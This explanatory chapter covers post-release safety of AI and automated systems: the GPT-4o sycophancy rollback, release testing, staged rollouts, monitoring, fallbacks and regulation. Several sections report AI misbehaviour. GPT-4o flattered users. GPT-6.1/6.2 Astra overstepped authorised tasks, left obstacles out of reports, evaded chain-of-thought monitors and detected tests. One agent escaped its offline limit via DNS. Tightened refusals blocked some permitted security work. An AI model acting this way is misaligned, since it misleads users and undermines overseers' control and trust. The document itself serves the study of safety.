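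The usual precaution is to rerun old tests on each new version. OpenAI does this with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. It checked that GPT-6 Astra resisted the jailbreaks testers had found earlier. Such tests can show that an old problem hasn't returned, but they won't reveal a new kind.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

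The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had first said that it focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

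Changes that are harmless separately can together cause a problem. Suppose the main reward can counteract a pull towards flattery of up to five units, and three changes each add two. The model passes its tests with any one or two of the changes, but all three together exceed the limit. Developers can discover this only by testing the model with all three changes and measuring flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results of its automatic behaviour tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it at length, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly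 off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update because users had responded well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, and finished about 24 hours later.

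Restoring an old version works better for software than for machines, because an intact copy of the old model behaves as it did before. But it also brings back the old version's faults and removes any improvements. It would not have helped with the false touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander, for example, because no earlier version of the software was free of the flaw.

This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company can't say how much each change contributed. The account is still believable on the main point, because OpenAI admits that testers had noticed something and that releasing the update was "the wrong call". The A/B test correctly measured whether people liked the model at first, but OpenAI wrongly treated this as evidence that the model was good for them. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when they are hard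 to measure and the A/B results look good.

### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI did hold back a release because of test results. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as a model that could handle complex tasks with less human help. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. In some tests it also gave an inaccurate account of its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in either respect.

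GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Press reports did not identify the evaluations. The model had improved in other ways. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* says it was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. The two changes may be related, because a model trained to keep going may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

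The tests caught this regression because OpenAI was measuring the behaviour that got worse, and the company was willing to delay a product over it. With GPT-4o, it had no release test for sycophancy and overruled the testers who noticed something wrong. But the reports on GPT-6.1 give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was or whether OpenAI would have accepted a slightly smaller one.

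Blocking a release doesn't fix the model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day and quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it acts as people intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. GPT-6.1 had also fallen short on honest reporting, and this time OpenAI released the model anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra's decline may be much smaller than GPT-6.1's, but the quoted findings don't compare the two.

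In early tests, GPT-6.2 also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. It also tightened the default limits on cybersecurity help, because the new models are better at finding and exploiting software flaws. This safety measure made the product worse for some legitimate users. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

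GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading over time, so similar scores mean developers are losing ground. The published results don't prove that, but a pass is weaker evidence when the model detects the test.

### Limits on conditions and permissions

The most direct safeguard is to keep a system out of conditions where nobody has shown that it works. Makers of driverless cars define an *operational design domain*, the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which they designed the car. Ten test trips in heavy rain without a failure leave a possible failure rate of up to 26%, as calculated earlier, but this uncertainty hardly matters if the car doesn't drive in heavy rain. Waymo imposed such a limit on the day its car drove into floodwater.

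A limit works only if the system or its operator can tell when conditions have changed, such as when rain starts in the middle of a trip. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes partly because they did not recognise the construction zones, so a rule against entering construction zones would not have stopped them. Barring the cars from freeways altogether did stop them, but it also prevented all the freeway trips they would have made safely.

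For an agent, the equivalent is a limit on permissions. A company might let its agent read customer accounts but not delete them, and pay refunds of up to $50 without approval. If the agent misreads its instructions, it can lose at most $50 per refund. It could still pay 10,000 wrong refunds of $50, a total of $500,000, so the company also needs a daily limit on refunds.

The software that enforces a limit can have flaws. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was supposed to work offline, but Mint reports that it reached a public chatbot through a weakness involving DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI later resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access. Removing a connection is more dependable than filtering it, but it isn't an option for an agent that needs the internet for its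 work.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a *staged release*, a developer gives a new version to a small group, watches what happens and then expands access. This limits how many people a fault can harm before anyone notices it. It also protects against common-cause failure, because a fault in the new version can't affect every user at once.

A failure outside AI shows the risk of releasing an update to everyone at once. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers were affected. Sending the update first to even 1% of those computers would probably have revealed the fault within minutes, because crashes are hard to overlook. The company then began to release such updates in stages.

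Rarer faults are harder to catch this way. If the first group uses a system 10,000 times, a fault that affects one use in 1,000 will almost certainly occur, but one that affects one use in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring. Users also have to notice the fault. GPT-4o's A/B test was a small staged release, and its users rated the sycophantic model favourably. The full release then took about a day, and OpenAI needed two more days of monitoring to be sure something was wrong. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but only if OpenAI had been looking for the right problem.

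A developer can also release a product's abilities in stages. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity functions of GPT-6 Astra to a group of testers before offering them to more people who defend computer systems. This reduces the risk of misuse and gives the company time to learn. But safe use by expert testers is limited evidence about how beginners will use a system.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

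If a model could recognise cases unlike those in its training data, it could pass them to a person. Developers usually score how familiar each input is and choose a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence in its answer. Other scores measure how far the input is from the training examples in the model's internal representation.

The benefit depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and a company sends the 200 with the lowest scores to a person. If those 200 include 60 of the model's 100 mistakes, the error rate on the other 800 falls to 5%. If the score is no better than chance, the 200 will include only about 20 mistakes, and the error rate on the rest will stay at about 10%. Some recent agents are close to this second case, since Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents' confidence barely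 separated successes from failures.

Measures of familiarity can also be badly wrong. In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on small photographs of things such as dogs, frogs and trucks to estimate how probable an image was. The models gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on, so a detector that rejected improbable images would have let the house numbers through.

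A model that relies on a shortcut, such as identifying birds by their background, may give a wrong answer for a bird on a pavement, although it has seen many birds and many pavements. Detectors of unusual inputs can miss this case because only the combination is new. They work best on obviously strange inputs, such as a photograph of a cat sent to a model that reads X-rays. Catching such mix-ups is useful because they do happen, but the cases that detectors miss are more dangerous.

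### Monitoring for decay

Because the world changes after release, a model's owner has to keep checking it. The most reliable method is to compare its answers with the right ones as they become known, but this can be slow. Suppose a hospital's model used to be wrong on 5% of cases and is now wrong on 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm, the hospital needs the right answers for about 400 new cases. If a doctor checks ten cases a week, that takes 40 weeks. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 9,000 cases.

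Monitoring the inputs is faster, because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. A program might compare this month's patients with last year's and raise an alarm if their average age or blood pressure has shifted. But input monitoring can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs looking the same. It may also raise too many false alarms. If a program runs 50 independent checks each month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%.

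Agents need much faster monitoring, since they can do damage in seconds. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The company then added more monitoring and isolated its test environments better. Monitoring limits damage only if a person or program acts on the alerts. When the training agent got online in September, an alert reached OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more, as Mint reports. An agent running one command every ten seconds would complete about 900 in that time.

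Infobae reports that OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards its released products had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, it had effective safeguards but was not using them where the agents were running. But OpenAI already knew the details of the attack when it ran those tests, as Uber did when it simulated the Tempe crash.

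Some monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which can reveal what it plans to do. But in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring, according to findings thezvi quotes. A monitor that also checks the model's commands is harder to evade, although it may detect the problem only after the model has acted.

### Warning signs during training

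Mechanics can hear a worn bearing before it fails. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked for a comparable warning in models still in training. Monin tried to predict, from the training data alone, when a model would start to do worse on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which is data of a different kind from the training data.

The experiment trained small neural networks to classify handwritten digits from a standard collection as 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. Every training image also had one coloured pixel in a corner that indicated the correct answer. In many runs, the network was at first about equally accurate with and without the pixel. Later it came to depend on the pixel, and its accuracy on images without it fell behind. Degradation was counted as starting when the gap exceeded five percentage points and stayed above that level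 for most of the next 90 training steps.

A simple statistical model then estimated whether this would happen within the next 200 steps. It used nine quantities that developers can record during training, such as the network's confidence, its error on the training data and how much its parameters were changing. For each, it used the current value and the average, spread and trend over the last 100 steps.

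The predictions were right 74% of the time on new runs, compared with 50% for guessing or for predictions based only on how long training had lasted. In runs where the network never degraded, the predictor raised false alarms at about 3% of the moments checked. When it used only current values, without the recent history, it raised them at 75% to 82%. Over a full run of 12,000 steps, a 3% rate would mean false warnings at about 350 steps, though many of these would probably be consecutive.

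The result is a proof of principle, far from a usable alarm. Monin knew what the shortcut was, made it perfectly reliable, and excluded runs in which the network degraded too early. The same predictor's accuracy fell to 58% on a network of a different design, where a version that used only the network's confidence and uncertainty reached 65%. Nobody knows whether the method would work on large models, or on shortcuts that are right only most of the time. It also can't help once a model is in use, because training has stopped and the cause of failure may be a change in the world.

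### Handing over to a simpler system or a person

When a system gets into trouble, a backup can take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described one way to arrange this in 2001. A complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify normally runs the machine. A much simpler controller, which engineers can check thoroughly, is kept ready. A third program monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the machine back to safety.

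A fallback has to take over early enough to prevent a crash. In Tempe, one that relied on ordinary braking would have needed to take over at least 2.2 seconds before the impact. The Volvo's own emergency braking, a simpler fallback, could have braked harder and later, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's simulations, though optimistic, suggest that it could have prevented the collision.

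Unlike a backup copy, a simple fallback does not share every design fault of the original system, but it still needs correct information and a safe action to take. Stopping is usually safe for a car in a quiet street but not for an aircraft in flight. Cruise's pull-over was also a fallback, and it caused the worst injuries because the car had misjudged the collision.

People can handle situations that a system's designers did not anticipate, but only if they have time and are paying attention. Suppose 20 remote workers help driverless cars, and each needs 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute, which is plenty for a large fleet on a normal day. If a power cut makes 1,000 cars each send a request every five minutes, 200 requests arrive every minute and the queue grows by 160 a minute.

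Reviewers may also become less careful as a system improves. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of its tasks and an alert reviewer misses one mistake in ten, so customers receive mistakes in 1% of tasks. If a better agent makes mistakes in 2% of tasks, but the reviewer has grown used to good work and misses half of the mistakes, customers still receive mistakes in 1% of tasks. One remedy is to mix in deliberate errors and check whether the reviewer finds them, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

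### A standard for hazards without a malfunction

Road-vehicle engineers have a standard for accidents in which nothing breaks. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. It applies when a system works as built but is still dangerous because the specification left something out, the sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation, or a driver misuses the system in a way the maker could have foreseen. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor.

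The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The car approaches an ordinary red light | An odd situation that the car would handle safely |
| Hazardous | A person crosses away from a crosswalk, and the software can't predict it | A combination of events that nobody has considered and the car would mishandle |

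For a known hazardous situation, engineers identify what triggers the danger, improve the system or restrict its use, and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They look for unknown hazardous situations by driving in varied places, running simulations with random variations, and studying records from cars already in use. They can then address each situation they find in the same way. Nobody can show that every hazardous situation has been found, so the standard calls for evidence that the risk from those still unknown is acceptably low.

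Statisticians can roughly estimate how much remains undiscovered, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. Suppose a fleet of cars records 10,000 unusual events and engineers sort them by type. If 150 types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new type is about 150/10,000, or 1.5%. The estimate holds only if the cars keep driving in similar conditions, and it depends on how finely the engineers divide the types. It also doesn't show how dangerous the next new event will be.

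The standard's categories would have been useful at Uber, where jaywalking was a known hazardous situation that the software did not handle. A review based on ISO 21448 should have covered it. Such a review would have helped less with the Cruise accident, where the chain of events was much stranger, although asking generally what the car does after any collision might have exposed the danger.

The same method would be harder to apply to a chatbot. Driving situations vary widely, but they all involve vehicles, people and objects moving through space. Users can ask a chatbot about almost anything, so its makers have no comparable way to list the situations it might face and judge how many they have missed.

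### Legal duties after release

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how their products perform for as long as people use them. A maker that learns of a serious incident generally has 15 days to report it, or 10 days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Organisations that use such a system must also monitor it and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

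Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since 2 August 2025.

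In the United States, the FDA's rules for medical devices already apply to devices that use AI. A manufacturer has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The limit is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Revised quality rules, in force since 2 February 2026, also require manufacturers to have procedures for handling complaints and correcting problems.

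The FDA also lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it intends to make to a model, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025. A plan could require the manufacturer to count regressions before each update, but it covers only the changes it describes.

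Reporting rules depend on someone recognising that a device contributed to the harm. A surgeon can see that a tool has broken, but if a sepsis model gives no alarm for a patient who later dies, the staff may never learn that it should have given one, in which case nobody will file a report. The EU's requirement that makers keep measuring performance could reveal such misses if the maker can find out what happened to the patients for whom the model raised no alarm.
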